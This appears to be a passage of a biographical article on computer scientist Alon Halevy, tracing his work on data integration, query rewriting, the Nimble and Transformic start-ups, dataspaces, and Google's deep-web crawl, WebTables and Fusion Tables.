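# Alon Halevy: from data integration to the social effects of AI

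## Stanford, AT&T and the problem of querying many databases at once

Alon Halevy is an Israeli-American computer scientist whose main subject is data integration: answering questions from several databases that different people designed independently, as if they were one. Until 2000 his surname was Levy, and his papers of the 1990s carry that name. In 2021 he received the Edgar F. Codd Innovations Award of SIGMOD, a society of database researchers, as the list in SIGMOD Record shows. His posts since the doctorate are:

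- 1993: PhD in computer science, Stanford University
- 1993–1997: AT&T Bell Laboratories, then AT&T Laboratories
- 1998–2005: professor at the University of Washington; founder or co-founder of Nimble Technology (1999) and Transformic (2004)
- 2005–2015: Google, as head of its structured data research group
- 2015–2018: chief executive of Recruit's AI laboratory, later Megagon Labs
- From 2019: Facebook AI, later Meta
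- Since 2024: Google Cloud

The dates up to 2004 come from the speaker's profile for *Data Integration: The Teenage Years*, a 2006 conference talk by Halevy, Rajaraman and Ordille. The biography for HKUST's *IAS Distinguished Lecture* covers his career from Washington to Megagon Labs. According to Underline, a site that hosts conference talks, he moved to Facebook in August 2019.

### From artificial intelligence to databases

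Halevy earned his first degree, in computer science and mathematics, at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem in 1988, then went to Stanford to work on artificial intelligence. His advisers were Richard Fikes, who co-developed the early planning program STRIPS, and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems. Halevy chose knowledge representation, a branch of AI in which researchers write what a program should know as statements in a formal logic and the program derives answers from them.

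Years later, in an interview at Stanford that Brad Allen published, Halevy said he had come to "solve" AI and had thought a five-year PhD would be enough. He wanted to get people the information they need at the right time and place. Logic turned out to be a rigid tool for that because every statement in it is either true or false. "I realized that I am not going to solve AI," he said, whereas with databases he could get things done and contribute to products. He said he made the switch during his PhD. He also joked that data integration guarantees tenure because nobody will ever finish it.

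The papers suggest a more gradual move than the comic account in the interview. Halevy's research at Stanford concerned how a program can tell which parts of a large body of knowledge are irrelevant to a given question. *Irrelevance in Problem Solving* (Levy) offered a general framework for defining irrelevance. *Exploiting Irrelevance Reasoning to Guide Problem Solving* (Levy and Sagiv, 1993) gave algorithms that look at only a small part of the knowledge base, so their conclusions still hold when other parts change. A later article with his adviser, *Speeding up inferences using relevance reasoning* (Levy, Fikes and Sagiv), already listed gathering information from distributed systems as one use, where a similar method could rule out irrelevant databases.

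Halevy's employer was called AT&T Bell Laboratories when he joined in 1993 and AT&T Laboratories when he left in 1997. The change had come by the time of his best-known paper from those years, *Querying Heterogeneous Information Sources Using Source Descriptions* (1996), which lists him, as Levy, at "AT&T Research" and Joann Ordille at Bell Laboratories. Their coauthor Anand Rajaraman was a Stanford student who did part of the work as a visitor.

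### One question, several databases

A database can answer questions about its own tables, but questions that need tables from several databases are harder to answer because each designer chose different tables, column names and conventions. Halevy, Rajaraman and Ordille, in the paper that accompanied their 2006 talk, use the example of someone who wants reviews of the Woody Allen films now showing nearby. In the early days of the web, that person had to find Allen's films on IMDB, check which were playing on a site such as 777film.com, and then look up their reviews on a newspaper's site.

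A data integration system does that work itself. Its user sees a single description of tables and columns, called the mediated schema. For the film question, it might include one table of films and directors, one of showings and one of reviews. These tables hold no data, because the data stay at the sites. For each site, the system keeps a source description that relates the site's data to the tables of the mediated schema.

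An engineer can write those descriptions in either of two directions, both of which use views. A view is a named query whose result can serve as a table. In the older approach, global-as-view, the engineer defines each table of the mediated schema as a view over the sources. For example, the table of cars for sale might be defined as everything at site 1 plus everything at site 2. To answer a question, the system replaces the table's name with its definition. Because that definition mentions every source, the engineer has to revise it whenever a site is added. *Compiling source descriptions for efficient and flexible information integration* identifies this re-engineering as the drawback of global-as-view and lists Multibase, HERMES and TSIMMIS among the systems that used it.

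Local-as-view instead describes each source as a view over the mediated schema. The entry for a luxury car dealer would describe a site with cars for sale at $20,000 or more. The entry doesn't refer to any other site, so adding a source doesn't require knowledge of the others, however many there are. The price floor also lets the system skip the site when a buyer asks for a cheaper car. Halevy and colleagues trace the idea to knowledge representation, a field that separates statements of fact from how a program will use them. They based their own system's mediated schema on a description logic, one of that field's formal languages.

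The drawback of local-as-view is that the descriptions don't specify how to build an answer, as a definition such as "site 1 plus site 2" would. A description such as "this site holds expensive cars" only gives a fact about one site. For every query, the system must therefore work out which combination of sources yields what the user wants, a problem called query rewriting.

### Rewriting a query so that it uses only views

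In *Data Integration: From the Enterprise into Your Kitchen*, slides for a talk at the database theory conference PODS, Halevy (2017) illustrates the problem with an example about scientific papers. The schema has two tables: cites(X,Y) holds when paper X cites paper Y, and sameTopic(X,Y) holds when the two papers share a topic. The user wants all pairs of papers that share a topic and cite each other. The system cannot read either table directly and has only two views, V1 and V2. In the notation below, ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and".

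```
Query:      q(X,Y)  :- sameTopic(X,Y), cites(X,Y), cites(Y,X)

View 1:     V1(A,B) :- cites(A,B), cites(B,A)
View 2:     V2(C,D) :- sameTopic(C,D), cites(C,C1), cites(D,D1)

Rewriting:  q'(X,Y) :- V1(X,Y), V2(X,Y)
```

V1 lists pairs of papers on any topic that cite each other. V2 lists pairs on the same topic in which each paper cites something, but does not record what. Neither view answers the question alone, so the rewriting takes the pairs that appear in both.

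To check that this is right, one unfolds the rewriting, which means replacing each view with its definition:

```
Unfolding:  q''(X,Y) :- cites(X,Y), cites(Y,X),
                        sameTopic(X,Y), cites(X,Z), cites(Y,W)
```

The unfolding contains all three conditions of the original query, so every pair it returns is a correct answer. It also requires that X cites some paper Z and Y cites some paper W. These extra conditions exclude no correct pairs, because if X and Y cite each other, Y can serve as Z and X as W. The rewriting is therefore equivalent to the original query, meaning that the two return the same pairs whatever the tables contain. Halevy's slides repeat the exercise with Facebook friends who follow each other on a social network. There the second view requires each person to have some follower, and the same argument shows that the extra conditions are redundant.

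A reader can find the rewriting by eye when there are only two views. In *Answering queries using views*, Levy, Mendelzon and Sagiv (1995) asked how hard the task is in general. They showed that one can obtain every possible rewriting by examining containment mappings from the views to the query. Such a mapping assigns a view's variables to the query's variables so that each condition in the view turns into a condition of the query. In the example, the mapping for V2 assigns C to X, D to Y, C1 to Y and D1 to X.

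Their main result is that finding a rewriting is NP-complete when both the query and the views are conjunctive (their conditions are joined only by "and") and contain no built-in comparisons such as "less than". Finding a minimal rewriting is also NP-complete, as is finding a complete one, which uses only the views. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in the size of the input, and such a method could be used to solve every other problem in the class NP in polynomial time. The difficulty comes independently from the number of possible containment mappings and from deciding which conditions of the original query can be removed. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds rewritings, and finds the minimal one under certain conditions.

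Halevy (2001) notes in *Answering queries using views: A survey* that if a query without comparisons has n conditions and an equivalent conjunctive rewriting exists, then one exists with at most n conditions. A program looking for such a rewriting therefore has a large but finite set of candidates to search.

### When the sources do not hold everything

An equivalent rewriting is often impossible because the sources are incomplete. No website lists every car for sale, and some facts are on no site at all. Halevy illustrates this with university courses. One source lists all courses called "Database Systems" at any university, with their teachers. Another lists the PhD-level courses, numbered 500 and above, at the University of Washington. If a user asks who teaches "Database Systems" at Washington, the first source is enough. If the user asks for all graduate courses there, numbered 400 and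 above, the system can return the database courses from the first source and the PhD-level courses from the second. A compilers course numbered 450 is in neither source, so no rewriting can return it.

The system can look for a maximally contained rewriting. "Contained" means that it returns only correct answers to the original query, and "maximally" means that no other contained rewriting in the same query language returns all of those answers and more. In the course example, it is the union of the two partial lists.

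The phrase "in the same query language" matters because some questions can be answered only with a recursive query, one that feeds its own results back in. Suppose the only view records which pilot flew which aircraft on which date, each pilot works for one airline, and each aircraft belongs to one airline. A user wants to find everyone who works for the same airline as Mike. If Ann has flown an aircraft that Mike has flown, she works for his airline. If John has flown some other aircraft that Ann has flown, he does too. The chain can be of any length, so no query of fixed length finds everyone.

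Serge Abiteboul and Oliver Duschka introduced a stricter standard, called certain answers. An answer is certain if it is correct in every database that is consistent with what the sources contain. For example, a two-column table might have one source that shows only the first column and lists the value c1, and another that shows only the second and lists c2. If both sources are complete, the table must contain the row (c1, c2). If they may be incomplete, c1 and c2 could belong to different rows, so the pair is not a certain answer.

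By Halevy's account, Abiteboul and Duschka found that with incomplete sources a system can often compute all certain answers in polynomial time. With complete sources the problem is intractable in general (co-NP-hard in the amount of data), even for simple conjunctive queries and views, because what the sources leave out is also information. Under global-as-view the problem is always polynomial. Local-as-view therefore makes the engineer's work easier but query answering harder, and Halevy reads the difference in complexity as a hint that it is also more expressive than global-as-view.

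### The Information Manifold

Halevy put this into practice in the Information Manifold, which he built at AT&T with Rajaraman, Ordille and others. Levy and colleagues describe it as fully implemented, with access to more than 100 structured sources on the web. Search engines then, such as AltaVista and Lycos, matched keywords in documents and could do little with data behind a form. Users of the Information Manifold queried its mediated schema, which Levy and colleagues call the "world view" to stress that it stores no data.

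Their running example is a request for the prices and reviews of sports cars that are for sale and were made in 1992 or later. Five sources are available.

| Source | Contents | Input it requires | Part in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Used cars for sale | Category or model | Cars and prices |
| 2 | Luxury cars for sale, above $20,000 | Category | Cars and prices |
| 3 | Vintage cars for sale, made before 1950 | Model | None: the dates contradict the query |
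| 4 | Motorcycles for sale | Model | None: the schema declares cars and motorcycles disjoint |
| 5 | Reviews of cars made after 1990 | Model and year | Reviews |

For each condition in the query, the system first collects the sources that could satisfy it into a "bucket". It leaves out any source whose description contradicts the query, which excludes sources 3 and 4. It then tries combinations of one source from each bucket and keeps those that would return only correct answers. Sources 1 and 5 make one valid plan and sources 2 and 5 make another, and the user gets the results of both.

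A valid plan may still be impossible to carry out, because a web form accepts only certain queries. Each source therefore has a second description, its capability record, which lists the inputs it requires, what it returns, and the filters it can apply. Source 5 requires a model and a year to return a review, so the plan must query a seller first. Source 1 can filter by year, but the system has to fetch all of Source 2's sports cars and discard the older ones itself. The authors proved that their algorithm finds a workable order in polynomial time whenever one exists, provided each source has a single capability record. Allowing several records per source would make the ordering problem NP-complete, but they found that one was enough in practice.

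Using buckets, the system examined 26 candidate plans for a request for the titles and years of films with Tom Hanks, while a search without them would have had to examine more than a million over 100 sources. On a 150-megahertz machine, it took less than a second on average to produce each plan. It began executing the first plan while still working out the rest, because a user may be satisfied before all the answers are in. These are good figures for planning, but the published experiments used only three queries and did not measure how many of the available answers a user received or whether those answers were right.

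A known weakness of the bucket method is that, if many sources pass the first step, it may still have to test a large number of combinations one by one. According to Halevy's 2001 survey, a later algorithm, MiniCon, needs far fewer combinations and handles hundreds of views. MiniCon checks how a query's variables link its conditions, so it rejects a source early if the source fits one condition but cannot connect to the others.

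The query planner did not handle two jobs: recognising when records at two sites referred to the same thing, and writing the source descriptions. To match records, the system looked for a unique identifier, such as a social security number, and otherwise used rules of thumb. Halevy's 2017 slides illustrate the difficulty with the names "Alon Halevy" and "Alon Levy". The team wrote the source descriptions by hand.

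In 2006, when the paper won a ten-year award, Halevy and colleagues reviewed which of its ideas had lasted. Local-as-view had, though researchers had by then combined it with its rival in a language called GLAV. They gave as much weight to the separation of what a source contains from how to use it to answer a query, two questions that earlier systems had run together. Commercial products worked on similar principles, with a mediated schema, mappings from the sources and a step that reformulated each query. Halevy and his colleagues were judging their own work, but they did so fairly modestly and shared the credit with other projects of the time.

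Other parts held up less well. A single mediated schema did not suit every case, because scientists from several disciplines who wanted to share data might never agree on one. Planning a query before executing it, as ordinary databases do, also failed when remote sites responded slowly or unpredictably. Halevy later listed further assumptions from the 1990s, including that sources are mostly structured and that a system should integrate all of them. He considered these reasonable for tens of sources, but by 2017 he was counting hundreds of millions.

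Writing the descriptions by hand proved to be the worst bottleneck. Whoever wrote one had to know both a formal language and what the columns meant to the business that had created them, and the system could not use the data until the descriptions existed. The 2006 paper calls fully automatic mapping between schemas "AI-Complete", meaning as hard as artificial intelligence itself, and sets the more limited goal of building tools that reduce the human labour. Halevy had left AI research at Stanford for databases because he could get things done in that field, and within a few years he was using machine learning to help map schemas.

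## The University of Washington, two start-ups and a textbook

Halevy joined the computer science faculty of the University of Washington in Seattle in 1998. According to his speaker profile on the lecture site VideoLectures, he founded the university's Database Research Group. His doctoral students there included Xin Luna Dong and Zachary Ives, who later became a professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Two lines of research from these years dealt with problems the Information Manifold had left open. Remote sites responded unpredictably, and someone had to write the source descriptions by hand.

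### Changing the plan while the query runs

An ordinary database keeps statistics on its own tables, such as how many rows each one has. A component called the optimizer uses them to choose an efficient order of steps before a query runs. Halevy (2007) pointed out in *Dataspaces* that a data integration system has few such statistics, if any. It also depends on networks with delays and bursts of traffic. A plan that looked good at the start may therefore turn out "arbitrarily bad", in the words of Halevy and colleagues.

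In his 2006 talk, also called *Dataspaces*, Halevy gave the example of a user who wants reviews of books by Tom Friedman. The system first asks one source for the titles, then sends a review site a separate request for each title. That works well for two books. If the first source returned several hundred and the review site took a few seconds per request, it might be faster to fetch the reviews in bulk and match them locally. The better method depends on the number of titles, which is unknown until the first source returns them.

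Adaptive query processing removes the strict division between planning a query and running it. The system runs part of a plan, observes how much data arrives and how quickly, and revises the rest. Halevy's group worked on this in Tukwila, a system that integrated XML data. Ives, supervised by Halevy and Daniel Weld, wrote his 2002 dissertation on efficient query processing for data integration. Halevy credited Michael Stonebraker's early database system Ingres with anticipating the basic idea, and also pointed to earlier work on planning in AI.

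### Learning mappings from examples

To connect a source to a mediated schema, someone has to match its columns to the schema's. Programs can look for clues in the column names, data types and values, but none of these is reliable alone. The Washington researchers noticed that the work is repetitive. An engineer integrating fifty property sites maps fifty schemas to the same mediated schema, so the first few mappings can train a program to predict the rest.

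In his 2007 lecture, Halevy used property listings to illustrate the method, which AnHai Doan and colleagues published in 2001. The mediated schema has columns for address, price, agent's phone and description. An engineer maps the site realestate.com by hand, matching its "phone" column to the agent's phone and its "comments" column to the description. The program then trains a classifier for each column of the mediated schema to estimate whether a new column matches it. One classifier might learn that a column with "phone" in its name holds the agent's number, and another that a column whose values often contain "fantastic" and "great" is a description.

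The program then processes a second site, homes.com. Its "contact-phone" column fits the first rule. The name "extra-info" is of little help, but the column contains phrases such as "Great beach", so the program matches it to the description. Because the program combines several kinds of clue, one can work where another fails. Doan's dissertation on the subject received an ACM award in 2003.

This method needs a mediated schema and some hand-made mappings to it. In 2005 Jayant Madhavan, Halevy and others extended the idea to any two schemas in the same field, using a large collection of other schemas as evidence. Halevy gives the example of a product table with a column called "name" and an empty music table with a column called "title". The two names have nothing in common, and the empty table has no values to compare. The program therefore searches its collection for columns that resemble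 each of them. It finds "albumName" for the first and "album" for the second, adds information about those columns to its descriptions of the original two, and compares again. Both descriptions now include the word "album", which links the columns. Finally, the program uses statistics from the collection to refine the matches.

Halevy said in his talk that the earlier, classifier-based method had mapped thousands of web forms "in little time". He gave no error rate, so it is hard to judge how much checking people still had to do.

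### Nimble Technology

In June 1999 Halevy started Nimble Technology with Weld and Linden Rhoads, a former internet executive. The Seattle Times' *California firm buys Seattle's Nimble* (2003) and eWeek's *Actuate Acquires Nimble* (2003) both trace the company to a five-year research project at the university. If the project came before the company, as eWeek reports, it began well before Halevy arrived.

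Companies that wanted to query several databases together usually built a data warehouse, a central database into which they copied the data in advance. Nimble, like the Information Manifold, left the data in place, an approach the industry called enterprise information integration.

Nimble's common format was XML, a way of writing data as text with labelled, nested elements. An XML entry for a CD can contain a title, a price and any number of artists, which are harder to fit in a single row of a table. Nimble's engine presented relational databases, older systems, plain files and web pages as one XML view. When a customer's application sent a query in an XML query language, the engine compiled it into a plan and ran the plan over the sources. Halevy had co-developed one such language, XML-QL, which later contributed to the standard language XQuery.

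XML made data integration easier to sell. "Say 'XML' -- get VC money", Halevy wrote of the late 1990s. But as he, Rajaraman and Ordille explained in a 2006 paper, the format gave companies a shared syntax without shared meanings. Two firms could exchange files whose labels made no sense outside the application that produced them, so someone still had to write the mappings. The start-ups were also ahead of research, because XQuery was unfinished and little had been published on running XML queries efficiently.

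Nimble raised $30 million from three venture capital firms. On 29 July 2003 Actuate, a Californian maker of reporting software, announced that it had bought the company. Gilbane's *Actuate announces acquisition of Nimble* (2003) records the purchase as complete that month. Actuate paid less than $10 million, according to The Seattle Times. It kept about 13 developers in Seattle and let the other 17 employees go. Nimble had not reached positive cash flow, and an Actuate vice president said it had signed up few customers. Nimble had been pitching a system to the Department of Homeland Security that would let officials check FBI, CIA and immigration databases before approving a visa, but had no contract. Actuate planned to build the technology into its own reporting software within six to nine months, according to CRN's *Actuate Acquires Nimble Technology*.

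Halevy later drew lessons from the wave of start-ups that included Nimble: "Performance was fine. Need management tools." He called the timing "less than optimal" in 2006 and wrote "Timing, timing, timing" a year later.

Others involved in the sale partly support his account. Matt McIlwain, an investor on Nimble's board, thought the market would take a long time to develop. In ESJ's *Actuate's Nimble Acquisition* (2003), the analyst Mike Schiff doubted that the product was "plug and play". He expected that customers might have to pay consultants to set up translation tables between sources, which was the old problem of writing descriptions by hand.

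Even an engine that performed well could be hard to sell. Halevy and colleagues recall that customers doubted whether live queries over remote sources could ever be fast and predictable. Administrators of carefully tuned databases often refused even to consider letting an outside engine query them, and warehouse vendors had begun to advertise real-time features of their own. The product category still survived most of these problems, and in 2007 Halevy listed IBM, BEA, Oracle and Actuate among its suppliers.

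### Transformic and the move to Google

Halevy founded his second company, Transformic, in 2004 to build search engines for the deep web, the content of databases behind web forms. A program that searches many such sites has to know what each form's fields mean, which is another case of the mapping problem. Transformic used the classifiers from the property example to create EveryClassified.com, which gave access to hundreds of classified-advertising sites.

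Google bought the company, almost certainly in 2005. A newspaper list of Google's acquisitions dates the purchase to 15 September 2006, but a blogger was already discussing it in January 2006, so the actual date was probably 15 September 2005.

Halevy started at Google in 2005, but some biographies list him at the university until 2006, perhaps because he kept his post there for a while. In February 2007 Google's head of engineering, Eustace (2007), still described him in *Congratulations are in order* as having "recently joined" from Washington.

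### Dataspaces

Learned mappings reduced the upfront work of integration, but the rule was still, as Halevy put it, "No mapping, no service." In December 2005 he, Michael Franklin and David Maier proposed an alternative, which they called dataspaces, in SIGMOD Record.

A dataspace takes in all the data within some boundary, such as a company or one person's computer, whatever form the data are in. Users can search everything by keyword from the start and add mappings later, only where closer integration is worth the effort, an approach called "pay as you go".

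The supporting software keeps a catalogue of sources and an index of their contents. It stores each connection it finds as a statement with four parts: two objects, the relationship between them, and a degree of certainty. For example, it might record, with 90% certainty, that "Alon Levy" and "Alon Halevy" are the same person. Dong and Halevy built one such system, Semex, for personal information. It linked people, messages and documents through relationships such as sender, attachment and co-author.

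Many mappings are missing, so the software can't always return an exact answer. Instead, it ranks several kinds of result together. It may find the answer itself, or a web form that would give the answer, with some fields already filled in. It may also return facts from which the user can work out the answer. If a user asks whether the Space Needle in Seattle is higher than the Eiffel Tower, it could return their heights, 184 and 324 metres.

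The mappings are supposed to accumulate as people use the data. If someone writes a query that joins two sources, the software can infer that the joined columns refer to the same kind of thing. Copying text between documents suggests that the documents are related. Halevy called this reusing human attention. It extends the principle behind the property example, where a few hand-made mappings produced many more.

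He found a working example at a hospital of the US Veterans Administration, which had about 150 hospitals and 800 clinics. Halevy (2007) reports in *Dataspaces for Veterans* that the organisation knew of at least 130 versions of its electronic patient record, each with a different schema. It had standardised only the vital signs. Doctors could still see everything else from another location, but perhaps only as plain text, which takes longer to read and can't be queried like local data. The organisation planned to standardise more terms as needed. Halevy admitted that he was reading his theory into a system that others had developed over more than a decade, so the hospital is better evidence that loose integration can be useful than that dataspace software works.

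The approach also moves some of the work from the engineer to the reader of the answers. Sources in a dataspace may contradict each other, for example by listing two salaries for the same employee, and the mappings may be wrong. Halevy argued that an answer means little unless the system also shows how it was derived, and he called for a single formalism to handle uncertainty, inconsistency and the origin of each answer. In 2007 he published a paper with Dong and Cong Yu on data integration with uncertainty. The approach's central promise is that benefits come early and grow with investment, but in his talks Halevy supports this with a sketched curve and no measurements.

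### The textbook

Halevy wrote about teaching data integration to undergraduates as early as 2003. By 2007 he was working on a textbook with Doan and Ives, and in September of that year he taught from its first chapters in a two-day course at Aalborg University in Denmark. He wrote on his blog that the students had helped him "debug the slides". Instead of lecturing on uncertainty, he showed them a short video about his paper with Dong and Yu.

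*Principles of Data Integration* appeared in 2012. It covers source descriptions, query rewriting, schema matching, record matching, query processing, XML, uncertain data and integration on the web. A neuroinformatics journal reviewed it the following year, a sign of interest from a field with many separately built databases.

### Honours

- **Sloan Fellowship, 1999–2000.** This is a fellowship for researchers early in their careers.
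- **Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers, 2000.** Halevy was one of 59 recipients that year, and NIH's *President Honors Outstanding Young Scientists* (2000) describes the award as the US government's highest honour for young researchers starting independent careers. The citation in NSF's *Alon Y. Levy* names theory and tools for building and managing websites, and dedication to teaching. It does not mention data integration. Halevy had worked on a website management system called Strudel.
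- **ACM Fellow, class of 2006.** Eustace gives the reason as contributions to data integration and knowledge representation. The ACM, the main international society for computing, announced the class on 8 January 2007. Nine of its 41 members came from databases, according to Tarbox (2007), in *Professor Stan Zdonik Named ACM Fellow*.
- **VLDB ten-year awards, 2006 and 2018.** The VLDB database conference gives this award to a paper from a decade earlier. The first was for the 1996 paper on the Information Manifold and the second for a 2008 paper on WebTables, a Google project.
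- **SIGMOD Edgar F. Codd Innovations Award, 2021.** ACM SIGMOD cited "pioneering work on the foundations of data integration" and integration at the scale of the web.

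## Google Research: the deep web, web tables, Fusion Tables and the dataset catalogue

At Google, Halevy led a research group on structured data, which is data that fits into rows and columns. He wrote on his blog in June 2009 that the group had set out in 2005 to explore how such data and the web fit together. He called the deep web the "first and most burning need".

### The deep-web crawl

Transformic had mapped each web form to a mediated schema, which was practical for classified advertisements but not for the whole web. *Harnessing the Deep Web* (Madhavan, Afanasiev and colleagues, 2009), which Halevy wrote with three co-authors, estimated that there were at least tens of millions of potentially useful forms, on every topic and in over 100 languages. A search engine using Transformic's method would also have to decide, for every search, which forms to contact and how to translate the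 user's keywords into their fields. Wrong guesses would send useless traffic to websites. Halevy told *Communications of the ACM* (2008) that the old approach "wouldn't work because of all the domain engineering required".

His group turned to a method called surfacing. The crawler fills in forms in advance, collects the web addresses of the result pages and adds those pages to the search index like any others. Google then doesn't have to query the forms when someone searches.

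The crawler first needs values to enter. A drop-down menu lists its values, but a text box does not. Most text boxes are search boxes that accept any keyword. For these, the crawler picks words characteristic of the site's pages already in the index, submits them, and extracts more words from the results. It repeats this until it finds no new words or has enough results, then keeps a small set of keywords that lead to varied pages. On a site about fine art, it might try "Picasso" and "Rembrandt".

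Other boxes accept only one type of value, such as a US zip code or a date. The crawler tries to match them to a small library of common types. It only has to identify that a box takes zip codes, whether the form finds shops or used cars.

The crawler next has to choose which fields to fill in together. Cafarella, Halevy and Madhavan (2011) report in *Structured Data on the Web* that the search form on cars.com had five inputs, and that trying every combination would have produced more than 200 million addresses for a site with 650,000 cars. The crawler therefore works through sets of fields step by step, submitting a sample of values for each set and comparing the resulting pages. It uses a set if the pages differ enough to make it "informative", and drops it if they are much the same, as they would be for a field that only changes the sort order. It also prefers pages with neither too many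 nor too few results. The number of submissions then depends on the size of the database, not on the number of possible combinations.

This procedure could still be wasteful when two fields depended on each other. With ten minimum prices and ten maximum prices, the crawler might generate 120 addresses, many of them for impossible ranges, even though ten would cover all the cars. About 20% of English-language forms hosted in the US appeared to contain such a pair. In 2009 the group had only early results on detecting such pairs.

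Madhavan and Halevy announced the crawl in April 2008, in a post that Bergman (2008) quotes, and described it as "a small number of queries" on high-quality sites. By January 2009, surfaced pages appeared in the results of more than 1,000 searches per second, in over 45 languages, though this figure doesn't measure how often the pages helped anyone. Two years later, the system covered several million databases in more than 50 languages.

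The distribution of that traffic is better evidence for the method. The 10,000 most productive forms accounted for only half of the deep-web results, and the top 100,000 for 85%. Popular topics already had plenty of pages that a crawler could reach, so the benefit came from rare searches and from sites such as government and charity portals, which had useful data but no money for search optimisation. No manageable set of mediated schemas would have covered these searches and sites.

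Surfacing could also answer questions that nobody had planned for. Madhavan and colleagues imagine a search for the MIT professor who won a SIGMOD Innovations Award, where the only source is a form that lists biographies by department. A data integration system would not connect the query to the form, because the form takes department names. A search engine that has already indexed the computer science page can match the query to the words on that page and find Michael Stonebraker.

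The method lost the structure of the data by turning database rows into text on a page. A search for "used ford focus 1993" may therefore return a listing for a 1993 Honda Civic whose seller says it gets better mileage than a Ford Focus. The crawler also could not handle forms that use the POST method, because all their result pages share one address. Nobody could tell what share of a site's database the crawler had reached, which Madhavan and colleagues called an open problem.

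Anand Rajaraman, Halevy's co-author on the Information Manifold, objected that surfacing meant "force-fitting dynamic data into a static document model". A user who clicks on a result gets a fresh copy of the page, but this only partly answers the objection, because the index that led there may be out of date. Communications of the ACM also raised the concern that the queries burdened sites that had not invited them. Halevy's group replied that the crawler's load was light and spread over time.

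### WebTables

The crawl turned databases into ordinary pages, and WebTables did the reverse by recovering small databases from pages that Google had already indexed. HTML, the language of web pages, has a tag for tables, such as a list of American presidents with their parties and terms of office. But designers used the tag far more often to position menus and text.

In *Uncovering the Relational Web* (2008), Cafarella, Halevy and colleagues began with 14.1 billion HTML tables from several billion English-language pages. Hand-written rules removed 89% of them, nearly all because they had fewer than two rows or two columns. More than a quarter of the 14.1 billion had only one cell.

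No simple rule could sort the rest, because two tables with identical markup may differ only in whether their contents make sense as data. The researchers asked two people to judge several thousand tables, then trained a classifier on their judgments. It used features such as the number of rows and columns, the share of mostly empty rows, the number of columns holding numbers or dates, and how much cell length varied. The researchers estimated from the judged sample that the crawl contained 154 million database-like tables, or 1.1% of the total.

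The classifier kept 81% of those 154 million tables, about 125 million, but only 41% of the tables it let through were genuine. The researchers chose this balance deliberately, because a search engine could still rank a bad table low but could not recover a good one that the classifier had rejected.

A second classifier checked whether the first row held column names, as it did in about 71% of the good tables. Column names don't always reveal a table's subject. A table with the columns "Name" and "Year" could list winners of the Boston Marathon or of the Oscars, and the explanation may be in the surrounding text.

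The column names turned out to be valuable in themselves. *WebTables* (Cafarella, Halevy and colleagues, 2008), which later won the VLDB ten-year award, counted how often each set of column names, or schema, occurred. It counted a schema only once per internet domain, so that a single site with thousands of similar pages could not distort the figures. Removing schemas and names that occurred only once left 2.6 million schemas and 5.4 million column names.

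From these counts one can compute how likely a column is, given another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the collection held only three schemas:

| Schema | Count |
|---|---|
| name, address, phone | 30 |
| name, size, last-modified | 50 |
| address, price, beds | 20 |

```
p(address)        = (30 + 20) / 100 = 0.5
p(name)           = (30 + 50) / 100 = 0.8
p(address | name) = 30 / (30 + 50)  = 0.375
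```

The last line is the probability that a table has an "address" column if it has a "name" column. Here it is lower than the overall probability of an "address" column, because "name" also occurs in lists of computer files.

The researchers measured how well two columns a and b fit together using pointwise mutual information, log(p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))). It is zero if the columns occur independently, positive if they occur together more often than that, and negative if less often. In the invented collection, "name" and "address" score log(0.3 / 0.4), which is slightly negative. In the real one, "make" and "model" had a high positive score, and "make" and "zipcode" a slightly negative one. The average score over all pairs of columns in a table indicates whether its schema is coherent.

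This average helped rank tables in a search engine that returned data sets instead of pages. In a test with 30 queries, the best ranking placed 47% of the ideal number of relevant tables in its top ten. Taking the tables from the top pages of an ordinary web search achieved 26%.

A tool also used the statistics to suggest columns to someone designing a database. Given "make", it proposed model, year, price, mileage and colour. Six people familiar with databases listed the columns they would expect in each of ten databases, and the tool found 46% of these on its first attempt and 62% within three. It did worst with ambiguous words. Given only "name", it proposed the columns of a file listing, which would not suit an address book.

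Another tool looked for synonyms, a recurring problem in data integration. It searched for pairs of common column names that never occurred in the same table but appeared alongside similar columns, as two names for the same thing should. It could learn that "hr" and "home run" mean the same thing in baseball tables, which no thesaurus would list. On average, four of its first five suggestions were correct.

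### What reached Google Search

In their retrospective *Ten Years of WebTables* (2018), Cafarella, Halevy and colleagues write that the table search engine, which Google released as an experimental site, "was not the killer application that we had hoped". Google Docs offered table search from November 2013 to September 2016, using only about a tenth of the collection to keep quality high.

Two features of Google's main search engine brought the tables to a general audience. In May 2014 Google began to show part of a table above the search results for questions such as the literacy rate of Malaysia. The software had to recognise when a user was looking for a fact, find the right table and cut it down to the relevant rows and columns. In August 2014 Google added facts from tables to the short descriptions under ordinary results, such as the breeder of a Kentucky Derby winner.

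These facts came from vertical tables, which list the properties of a single thing. The 2008 filter had discarded such "property sheets". Halevy told Allen's interviewer that getting table data into search results had taken about seven years.

According to the retrospective, the tables covered far more topics than Google's Knowledge Graph, a curated database of facts about people, places and other entities, but they were less accurate and mixed facts with opinions. These problems matter less on a results page that links to the source than in a voice assistant that gives one answer.

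### Fusion Tables

Both projects depended on data that others had already published. Fusion Tables, which Google launched on 9 June 2009, was meant to help more people publish their own data. Halevy said in the Stanford interview that databases are the hardest kind of software to use, and that people with interesting data usually don't care about databases.

Users could upload a spreadsheet of up to 100 megabytes without first defining a schema. The software guessed the type of each column, recognised places and offered suitable maps, timelines or charts. Users could keep a table private, share it with chosen people or publish it, which allowed search engines to crawl it. Collaborators could comment on a single row, column or cell.

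Users could also merge tables owned by different people. In Halevy's example, one person has data on water resources by country and another has data on malaria. The software matches the rows by country and shows the columns side by side. The merged table is a view over the originals, and each owner keeps control of their own table. Users decided which columns matched, so nobody had to write the source descriptions that the Information Manifold required.

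The group left much of what database researchers value out of Fusion Tables. It had very little query optimisation and did not support large volumes of transactions or complex queries in SQL, the standard database language. Halevy told the blogger RVZ (2011), in *Google Fusion Tables. Interview with Alon Y. Halevy*, that other products already met those needs and that his users mostly wanted to share and display data. He called Fusion Tables a dataspace system, though he thought such systems were "still in their infancy".

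Journalists became the best-known users of Fusion Tables. Simon Rogers of the Guardian used it to map the military records from Afghanistan and Iraq that WikiLeaks had obtained. Halevy said the result drew 100 million page views in one weekend. The figure is his recollection, and he dated the episode to "2011 or 2012", although WikiLeaks released both sets of records in 2010. He stressed that the data set was not large. He cared about how many people saw it and how it affected their lives.

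Google closed Fusion Tables in December 2019, four years after Halevy had left the company.

### Goods and Dataset Search

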